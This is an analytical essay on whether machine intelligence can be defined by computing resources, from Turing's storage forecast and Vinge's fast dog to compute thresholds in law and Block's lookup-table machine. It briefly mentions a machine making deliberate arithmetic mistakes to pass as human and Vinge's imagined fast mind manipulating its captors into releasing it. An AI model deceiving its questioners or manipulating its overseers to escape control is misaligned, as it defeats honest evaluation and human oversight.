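# Can machine intelligence be measured by storage, processing power and accumulated knowledge?

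## What it means to define intelligence by computing resources

A resource definition of intelligence treats intelligence as the amount of storage, processing power, connection bandwidth or accumulated knowledge a computer has, or some mixture of these. Much of its appeal is that engineers already measure most of these resources in fixed units. A definition in bits and operations per second would put brains and machines on one scale, and anyone could then use hardware price trends to predict when machines will match brains. People have reasoned this way since the first electronic computers, but few have explicitly offered it as a definition, and it appears more often as an assumption in forecasts.

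The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the two apart correctly after five minutes. Storage is the only hardware figure in the prediction.

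Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6, and the computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000. When two machines are joined, their numbers of states multiply, so their capacities, being logarithms, add. Turing was counting what we now call bits. A capacity of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine.

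Turing based the storage figure partly on the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing inclined to the low end and guessed that most of that capacity was used for visual impressions. Speed was not much of a concern, since the parts of a computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. The remaining problem, in Turing's words, was "mainly one of programming". At Turing's own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. That comes to about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), so the storage figure is also roughly the length of the program they would have to write. Turing wanted a faster method, and proposed building a simple machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

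Turing named a quantity of computing resources, but his test for intelligence was conversation. The computer scientist John McCarthy took a similar line on speed decades later, writing in *What is artificial intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Turing came closer to defining intelligence by resources when he answered critics who complained that machines lack diversity of behaviour. He said this complaint was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity".

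Others give computing resources a larger role in intelligence. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 in thirty years (Fortune, 2017). Total Telecom (2017) reported more of his reasoning, which was that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than a brain has neurons, a number Son put at 30 billion. The reported argument does not connect a transistor count to an IQ score. IQ ranks a person within a population whose average is 100, usually with a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, far above any person's score. Son was more cautious in SoftBank's *It all began with a photo* (2025), writing that processing power and speed "may translate into raw intelligence", and that compassion and a sense of humanity matter more.

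Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are chiefly computation and data. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

The most explicit proposal is an "AI IQ". Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled it on the standard plan of a computer and wrote it as a weighted sum:

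Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), with a + b + c + d = 100%

Here I is the ability to take in knowledge, O the ability to put it out, S the ability to master and store it, and C the ability to create it. All of these except C are close to being resources. In practice, though, Liu and colleagues scored systems with banks of test questions. Google's search engine scored 26.5 in 2014, and six-year-old children scored 55.5. They also sorted systems into grades by whether their stores of knowledge can grow, be shared and produce something new. In the top grade, all four quantities approach infinity. They put AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players four games to one, in the third grade with home computers and mobile phones, so the grades do not measure skill at Go.

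### The quantities and their units

Storage is the number of bits a system can hold. Processing power is the number of operations it performs per second. For arithmetic on decimal numbers, the unit is FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single operation. Bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which a system takes in or gives out information. Accumulated knowledge has no agreed unit. One can count the bits in a body of text, the words a system has learned from, or the quiz questions it gets right, and these counts need not agree.

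Three examples give a sense of scale: a good laptop with a one-terabyte drive, a human brain, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a language model that the programmer Simon Willison was running on a laptop in November 2026. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but the "27B" in this smaller model's name means that it has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

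| | Laptop | Qwen 3.8 27B on the laptop | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 8 × 10¹² bits | 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, at 4 bits per parameter | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, the range Turing gave |
| Processing | about 10¹³ FLOP/s | about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s while writing | perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals between neurons per second |
| Bandwidth, outward | 10⁸ to 10⁹ bits/s over a network | under 200 bits/s of text | about 40 bits/s in speech |
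| Knowledge | whatever files are on the drive | what training left in the parameters | what a life has taught |

These are round figures. The model's processing figure assumes that it performs two operations per parameter for each word-piece and writes ten word-pieces a second. The brain's figures are guesses, since nobody knows how many arithmetic operations one signal between neurons is equivalent to. The table still shows that a single system can have a lot of one quantity and little of another. *Mind and Machine Intelligence* compares the human mind to a Formula One car on bicycle wheels, because it has enormous power but a very narrow channel of communication. It compares computers to go-karts, which have less power and tyres to match it.

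Storage capacity also doesn't measure knowledge, because a blank drive has the same capacity as a full one but holds no knowledge. Turing noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* comes to 2 × 10⁹ bits. The laptop's drive could hold 4,000 such sets, and the model's parameters take up as much space as about 54.

"Input and output" needs similar care, because writers on machine intelligence use the phrase in two senses. It can mean bandwidth, the rate at which data flows, or a mapping, the pairing of questions with answers by which somebody judges a system. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, receives the reply 105621. The bandwidth is six digits in half a minute, or about two-thirds of a bit per second, and the answer is wrong by exactly 100. (Turing remarks later that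 a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.) Shortening the pause to a microsecond would multiply the bandwidth without correcting the answer. A resource definition concerns bandwidth, whereas the imitation game, like nearly every test since, concerns the mapping.

### Three claims of different strength

Someone who equates intelligence with computing resources may be making any of three claims. The strongest is the identity claim, that intelligence consists in having these resources. The proxy claim is that the resources rise and fall with intelligence closely enough to be used to measure or forecast it. The weakest is the necessity claim, that a given level of intelligence requires some minimum of resources.

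Distance running has a close parallel. Physiologists measure the most oxygen a person's body can take up per minute. A high oxygen uptake is not the same thing as running a marathon well, since some cross-country skiers have higher values than runners who would beat them on the road. Yet across a mixed crowd of adults, the measurement predicts finishing times fairly well. Running a marathon in two and a half hours also requires a good deal of oxygen, though the exact minimum depends on how efficiently the runner moves. One skier with a high uptake who runs slowly is enough to refute the identity claim. To refute the proxy claim, a critic would need to show that the correlation fails across the crowd. Refuting the necessity claim would require finding a runner who holds the pace on less than the supposed minimum.

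If someone deletes Qwen from a laptop, the laptop can no longer hold a conversation, even though its storage, processing power and bandwidth are unchanged. This is an argument against equating a machine's intelligence with its computing resources. A defender of the definition can only reply that the deletion removed accumulated knowledge. That reply is fair, but it makes the whole definition depend on accumulated knowledge, the only one of the four quantities with no agreed unit.

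The proxy claim has a long history in the testing of people. In the late nineteenth century, Francis Galton and James Cattell built intelligence tests from measures such as reaction time and colour discrimination. According to Fischler and Firschein's textbook chapter *Intelligence*, they assumed that these easily measured quantities correlated highly with intelligence. Alfred Binet argued for testing cognitive skills directly, and modern IQ tests descend from his. Altman's logarithm is also a proxy claim, despite the word "equals", because it rests on an observed regularity that could have turned out otherwise. The forecasts that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil drew from estimates of the brain's computing power are proxy claims as well.

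The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the necessity claim most clearly. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby (1961) argued that people and machines both show intelligence by selecting appropriately, and that neither can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. For instance, a system needs ten bits of information to pick the one right option out of 1,024 equally likely ones. The intelligence of people and machines therefore "cannot exceed their powers of receiving and processing information". Ashby treated these powers as a limit on intelligence, not a definition of it, and the same abstract describes goal-seeking processes as the intelligent processes *par excellence*.

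### Resources, performance and the ratio between them

A resource definition of intelligence measures what a system has rather than what it accomplishes. Some researchers instead include efficiency, or performance per unit of resources, in their definitions. Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. If two programs perform equally well but one needs a thousand times the computation, a resource definition ranks that program higher, while an efficiency definition ranks it lower.

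In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter rejected both rankings and proposed a formula based on performance alone. They called resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They reasoned that mentioning limits adds nothing if they are unavoidable, and that if some new kind of computer escaped them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machine was intelligent. They also imagined a rat with human-level powers of learning and problem solving, and argued that we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This seems right about how people use the word. It doesn't settle whether the rat's brain is better engineered, and Legg and Hutter agree that finding algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation is a key goal of the field.

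The ratio of intelligence to resources also changes, which is a problem for reading Altman's formula as an identity. The second of the *Three Observations* is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, the price per token (the word fragments that models read and write) fell about 150-fold. Moore's law, at the rate Altman quotes, would have roughly halved it. Thinner profit margins may explain some of the difference, but a good part probably comes from models that need less computation per answer. If the same intelligence takes fewer resources each year, intelligence and resources cannot be the same thing. Forecasters can still use resources as a proxy for intelligence if they also track efficiency.

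### What published definitions mention

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Only four of the AI researchers' definitions mention resources, and all four treat them as a limit to work within. Ten of these 18 refer to goals or ends, and thirteen refer to goals, adaptation or learning. Every definition from the dictionaries and expert groups refers to learning, adapting, acquiring knowledge or profiting from experience.

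In 1921, the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which is the closest definition in the collection to one based on computing resources. Another psychologist, F. N. Freeman, listed sensory capacity, quickness and span of attention, which roughly correspond to bandwidth, speed and working memory.

The tally calls for caution because the collectors adopted a definition based on goals and argued that the others pointed toward it. The engineer J. A. Horst distinguished "native intelligence", which lies in the information content of a system, from "performance intelligence", which lies in achieving goals. *Universal Intelligence* quotes both halves, while the *Collection* prints only the second, an omission that may matter. But restoring the first half would add only one resource definition to the AI researchers' list, which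 is hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

Critics argue that defining intelligence by computing resources leaves out goals and adaptivity. A number of bits or operations per second does not specify what counts as doing well, and without that we cannot distinguish a clever use of the hardware from a pointless one. A measure of stored knowledge would also rate two people equal if they know the same things today, even if one took a month to learn them and the other took ten years.

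The last objection is that a system might produce all the right answers without understanding any of them. Professor Jefferson made an early version of it in a 1949 lecture, saying he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that one could keep asking the machine questions about the sonnet, as an examiner does with a student suspected of parroting. Unlike the other objections, this one divides the *Collection* by source. Twelve of the 18 definitions from dictionaries and expert groups mention understanding or comprehension, but none of the 18 by AI researchers does. Legg and Hutter held that understanding is implicit in their own definition, since an agent without it would not succeed in a wide range of environments.

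## Processing power and communication speed

If a computer gets a processor a thousand times as fast and its software stays the same, every program that used to finish now finishes in a thousandth of the time. The output is the same, including any wrong answers, and a program that would have run forever still does. The extra speed therefore helps only with problems that the old machine would have solved eventually. It can still matter a great deal in practice, because a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute.

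### Fast dogs and fast people

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied this thought to minds. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge left the argument as a question, but its steps are easy to write out:

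1. Speeding up a mind gives it more thoughts per hour without changing the kinds of thought it can have.
2. No dog would arrive at human insights, such as a proof in geometry, however long it lived.
3. So a fast dog would not arrive at them either.
4. A fast enough dog would have more processing power than a person.
5. So a mind can have more processing power than a person and still be less intelligent.

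The fourth step needs less speed than one might expect. The cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, handles much of perception and planning. A dog's cortex has roughly 530 million neurons, and a person's has about 16 billion. If the neurons of both species do similar work, a dog's cortex sped up thirtyfold would send about as many signals per second as a person's.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which nobody can test because dogs live for about thirteen years. The evidence we have is that a twelve-year-old dog is no closer to geometry than a three-year-old one. Even if a dog with unlimited time and memory stumbled on a proof by trial and error, it would still have to recognise it as a proof, and the unlimited memory would be an extra resource on top of speed. Vinge added in an aside that we might see something different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before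 the speed-up. That seems right, and it implies that what the dog lacks is the right wiring.

Vinge agreed that a fast human mind is a different case. The same essay describes a prisoner confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One day for the captors is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge called this kind of speed-up "weak superhumanity" (the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote of "speed superintelligence") and kept the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than clock speed. The prisoner benefits so much because people can build on their own earlier work. With pencil, paper and patience, a person can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Extra time therefore helps a person far more than it helps a dog, and speeding up both equally would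 widen the gap between them.

The fast dog example shows that speed is not the same as intelligence, but speed could still be a proxy for intelligence among minds of one design. Vinge also accepted a form of the claim that intelligence requires a certain amount of processing power. He thought it "probably foolish" to expect a machine equal to a person before hardware matched the brain, but he allowed an exception for a mind that runs slowly on weaker hardware. A person slowed down a thousandfold would need about seventeen minutes for one second's thought but would eventually reach the same conclusions, so a minimum speed for intelligence makes sense only if there is a deadline.

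### What a millionfold speed-up buys in chess

Chess has deadlines, and the value of speed in it is easy to calculate. A player has about 35 legal moves in an average position. A program that examines every line of play must therefore look at 35 positions to see one half-move ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), at 35² = 1,225 to see two ahead, and at 35ᵈ to see *d* ahead. If the computer becomes *k* times as fast, the extra depth *x* that it reaches in the same time is given by

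35ˣ = k, so x = log k / log 35.

A millionfold speed-up lets a program search x = 6 / 1.544, or about 3.9, half-moves deeper. A program that used to look four half-moves ahead can now look almost eight ahead. Games commonly last around 80 half-moves, and searching every line to that depth would require examining more than 10¹²³ positions.

A better search method does much more. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent take its queen for nothing. It need not examine the opponent's other replies to the second move, because one good reply is enough to reject it. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it always leads to a move as good as the one full search would choose. In the ideal case, where the program always tries the best moves first, the number of positions grows only as 35^(d/2). The millionfold speed-up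 then adds about 7.8 half-moves. Ideal pruning on its own doubles the depth of any search, so a program that could look eight half-moves ahead can look sixteen ahead on the same computer. Getting those eight extra half-moves from hardware alone would require a machine about two trillion times as fast.

When a chess program stops looking ahead, it must judge whether the positions it has reached are good or bad. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, replaced the rules that experts had written by hand for this job with a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that over 60,000 test games the new version took 63 percent of the available points and came out 93 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Ranking the two versions by positions per second would have put the weaker one first, because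 the network was slower to run. The new version examined about 50 million positions a second, half as many as before, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), an amateur experiment, provides the most direct comparison of hardware and method. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, was rated 2415 on a 1994 PC, while Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on a modern machine. Running Rebel on a modern server gave it about 200 times the computing power and raised its rating by about 274 points, closing 23 percent of the gap. It still won none of its 1,911 games against Stockfish and drew 18. When hippke slowed Stockfish until the two were evenly matched, Rebel examined 16 million positions per move and Stockfish 20,000. These proportions would differ for other pairs of programs. Between two versions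 of Stockfish eight years apart, hardware accounted for about half of the improvement. Its share shrinks over longer periods because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last.

Speed during play can also mislead because a system may have done most of its computing beforehand. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind neural network that chooses chess moves without searching ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its training data included 15 billion move evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish, and producing the whole dataset took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one processor. The network's parameters hold a summary of the results of Stockfish's searches.

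Search during play still helps. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the top engines, which do search, were rated 3652 (Stockfish) and 3444 (Leela Chess Zero) on a computer rating list in April 2026. That list and Lichess use different scales, so their ratings cannot be subtracted from each other. Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and its developers credit its latest gains to a better evaluation network as well as better search.

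### Brain size in animals

Animals offer another test, because the number of neurons in a brain is a rough measure of its processing power. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Her method gives about 86 billion neurons for a human brain and about 257 billion for an African elephant's. Elephants have impressive memories and complicated social lives, but few people would consider them three times as intelligent as humans. Crows and ravens are more capable than one would expect from their neuron counts. A raven has only about 2 billion neurons in a brain of about 14 grams, yet members of the crow family make tools, remember where they hid food, and solve puzzles about as well as many monkeys.

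Defenders of neuron counts reply that the relevant neurons are those in the cortex, or the closest equivalent in birds. Nearly 98 percent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement and may have grown so large to manage the trunk. The elephant's cortex has 5.6 billion neurons, while ours has 16 billion. The raven has about 1.2 billion in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex. A capuchin monkey, one of the cleverer monkeys, has about the same number in its cortex, although its whole brain weighs nearly four times as much as the raven's.

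The regional count fits better, but it isn't perfect. In 2014 a team that counted cells under the microscope estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, well above the 20 billion or so that similar methods give for people. Nobody has shown that pilot whales are more intelligent than we are, though they are hard to test. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Among living people, brain volume and IQ correlate at about 0.24, according to a large 2015 meta-analysis, so differences in volume are associated with only about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

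The regional reply also changes the claim. A resource definition was supposed to let us compare systems without knowing how they work. But to leave out the cerebellum, we must already know which circuits do the thinking, and so something about how a brain uses its processing power.

### How much ability a FLOP buys

With AI models, researchers can directly measure the contribution of better methods. They measure how much training compute (the total number of operations used in training) a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and how quickly that number falls.

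Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a round-up of measured rates, includes a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a margin of error from roughly 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a lower figure of about 1.6-fold, based on a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The contest rules fix the model's size and training data, so this figure leaves out progress from better data.

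In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of the forecasting organisation Epoch AI put his best guess for algorithmic progress at tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess covers all of training, including post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model to carry out tasks. Two months earlier, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from about 40 tests and found a sixfold gain. The highest estimate here, sixtyfold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The institute tracked which model had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and its average depends on subjective weights.

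If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, these rates imply very different costs for matching it three years later:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed size and data | 1.6× | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Study in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10²² FLOP |
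| MIRI | 60× | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed conversion from FLOP to ability would be wrong by a factor of four within three years. Adjusting the conversion by date would not be enough either, because the gain also depends on the size of the training run. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. According to Epoch AI's figures from the same work, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so I would not put much weight on the exact number.

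Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the pattern with a made-up example in which one improvement saves a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and three-quarters in a run of 10²⁵. Forecasters try to allow for all this by multiplying a model's training compute by the efficiency gain to get its "effective compute", which is useful for extending trends. But they work out the efficiency gain from how well models perform, so effective compute cannot also serve as an independent measure of performance.

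The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts most of these points but still defends FLOPs as a unit of intelligence. He compares FLOPs to dollars. Dollars from different centuries can't be compared exactly, but among people living in the same place at the same time, those with more dollars are generally richer. Similarly, among transformers trained by the best current practice, those with more training compute are generally more intelligent. FLOPs are thus a "local" unit, suited to comparing similar systems, as neurons are for closely related species. Barak estimates that over 99.9 percent of the computation goes into pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, and argues that the later stages make a model more useful without adding much intelligence.

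A "local" unit of intelligence works only within one method, so it cannot be what intelligence consists in. It also cannot be used to compare brains with computers, which was much of the reason for wanting such a unit. It can still be a good proxy for intelligence while the method stays the same, but in 2025 the method changed within months. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 was more capable, by about as much as the leading models usually gain in a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. Barak could answer that the method had changed, but then the unit was valid only for a very short period.

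### Computing and communicating

Moving data often limits a computer's speed more than arithmetic does. For each word-piece the laptop model Qwen 3.8 27B writes, the laptop has to move all the model's parameters, about 13.5 gigabytes, from memory to the processor. At ten word-pieces a second, that is 135 gigabytes a second, a large part of what a good laptop's memory can deliver. A processor with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would write hardly any faster. Capacity to run AI and FLOP/s can also grow at different rates across the whole industry. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated from chip sales that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

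Communication with the outside world is a further limit, and it is much tighter for people than for machines. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed describing any intelligence by its "embodiment factor", its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. For a desktop computer, he took 10 billion FLOP/s and a connection of a billion bits per second, which gives 10 operations for every bit it can send. For a person, he took 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, one estimate of what simulating a brain would require, and about 100 bits per second for speech, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per bit. The brain figure could easily be a thousand times too high, but the person's embodiment factor would still be a trillion times the computer's.

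Lawrence argues that this narrow channel shaped human intelligence. Because we can share so little of what we think, we build detailed models of one another and choose our few words to fit them. In one of Lawrence's examples, someone comes home to find a partner silent on the sofa, goes straight to the kitchen and puts the kettle on. The partner hears it boil and bursts into tears, because she understands that the other already knows her mother is gravely ill. The sound of the kettle carries very few bits, and nearly all of the meaning comes from what the two people know about each other.

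The ratio depends heavily on what a machine is doing. When Qwen writes text on a laptop, it performs over two billion operations for every bit it puts out, far above Lawrence's figure of 10. But over a connection of a billion bits per second, one laptop can send another the whole model, with everything it has learned, in under two minutes. A person speaking at 100 bits per second would need about 34 years to convey the same number of bits.

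Bandwidth greatly affects how quickly knowledge spreads between minds, but it has much less effect on how intelligent each mind is. In later life the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could produce only a word or two a minute. If bandwidth counted as part of intelligence, he would have lost most of that part along with his speech.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. California's law on frontier models,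 in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The main criticism, made in *The Closing Window* (2026), is that as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will fit under any fixed threshold, so governments will have to keep lowering it. The method may eventually fail altogether, for instance if a single consumer graphics card becomes enough to train such a model. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, the ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only 10²² in 2026, below even the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support such thresholds.

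Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds the same year, want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can't test the model's abilities until it exists. The filter still catches the most advanced models because developers have been spending more as well as training more efficiently. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The filter works well for new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the largest models, but poorly for old ones, which smaller developers can reproduce a few years later with a fraction of the compute.

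Under the European rule, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing one on other grounds, including its test results and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

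## Storage and lookup tables

A program can skip a calculation if somebody has stored the answer in advance, just as engineers used to look up logarithms in printed books. A complete lookup table holds an answer for every possible input, so a program using it looks answers up instead of computing them. If we measured intelligence by storage, a large enough lookup table would count as very intelligent.

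### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary lookup table for conversation. Only finitely many typed exchanges fit into an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large, well-funded team of programmers lists all the exchanges in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what one person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

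The machine that uses this list, which philosophers now call Blockhead, is very simple. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues until the hour is up.

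Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Blockhead has that capacity, since the table covers even the questions that nobody happens to ask. Yet once we know how it works, Block argued, we can see that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he called psychologism. (By "intelligent" he meant being able to think at all, not being cleverer than someone else.)

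The example also counts against defining intelligence by storage, though that was not Block's purpose. Blockhead has far more storage than any brain and, if Block is right, no intelligence. Defending the definition by calling Blockhead highly intelligent would mean saying the same of a machine that has equally large tapes of random letters and answers every question with gibberish.

### The size of the table

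Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, worked out how big the table would be for much shorter conversations. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 100-word conversations is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

Choi gives each entry a reply of 100 words. Picking one word out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a reply takes about 1,300 bits and the whole table about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could hold a complete reply, the table would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ universes, and a table for conversations of 20 words would use all the atoms in ours.

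Block described a design that needs much less space. It arranges the conversations as a branching tree and stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only the interrogator's words multiply the branches. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ branches. Block also suggested using Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, which reduces the number to 850⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁶. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, for a conversation that takes less than a minute to speak. For a full hour, Block estimated that the original list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

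### Block's answers to his critics

Block thought it didn't matter that nobody could build the machine, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold for every machine we can coherently imagine. This is a good answer to anyone who identifies intelligence with behaviour or with storage. It has much less force against someone who only treats a long, sensible conversation as good evidence of intelligence. No machine in our universe could keep up such a conversation, whatever the subject, by looking up every reply, so a machine that succeeds must work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a complete lookup table.

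Block suspected that a smaller machine might still do as well as a typical person, who gets bored and misreads questions. It could combine some stored conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's words into questions. Whether that would work depends a lot on how hard the interrogator tries to expose it as a machine.

Another objection is that programmers supply the intelligence of every machine, so the argument would show that no machine can be intelligent. Block replied that programmers could build in general methods for learning and solving problems. The machine would then find answers that its makers never thought of, and the intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. Blockhead is more like Jones, a man in one of Block's examples who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once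 by relaying each one's moves to the other, so the brilliance is theirs.

Block's argument doesn't depend on the comparison with Jones. In a footnote, he considers a Blockhead that came into existence by cosmic accident, whose replies no programmer ever thought of. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is search a list. He is therefore objecting to the simplicity of the processing. He says intelligence requires a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles, but he doesn't say how much processing would be enough.

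The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding a condition on processing to the definition. An intelligent system must reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Blockhead fails because each extra word can multiply the size of its table by 10,000. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it judges a machine partly by its inner workings. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people might fail, because our brains may only postpone it. But if postponing it is enough, some compact version of Blockhead might pass.

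Block added that a computer could meet Dennett's condition by calculating the path of every particle in your body to predict what you would type. He thought this machine would not be intelligent either, though he admitted that his argument was incomplete. This argument is much less convincing than the one against the table, because the simulation would follow every step of your brain's activity as you thought.

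Some critics defend behaviour as the test of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Unlike a person, Blockhead has nothing left to say after an hour. Block's answer is that people die, so nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

### Choi's intelligence density

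Choi turned the contrast between a table and a compact method into a formula. He defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

C is the system's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its program and stored data. It doesn't include temporary storage the system uses while working. N is the number of independent outputs the system can give in response to different inputs.

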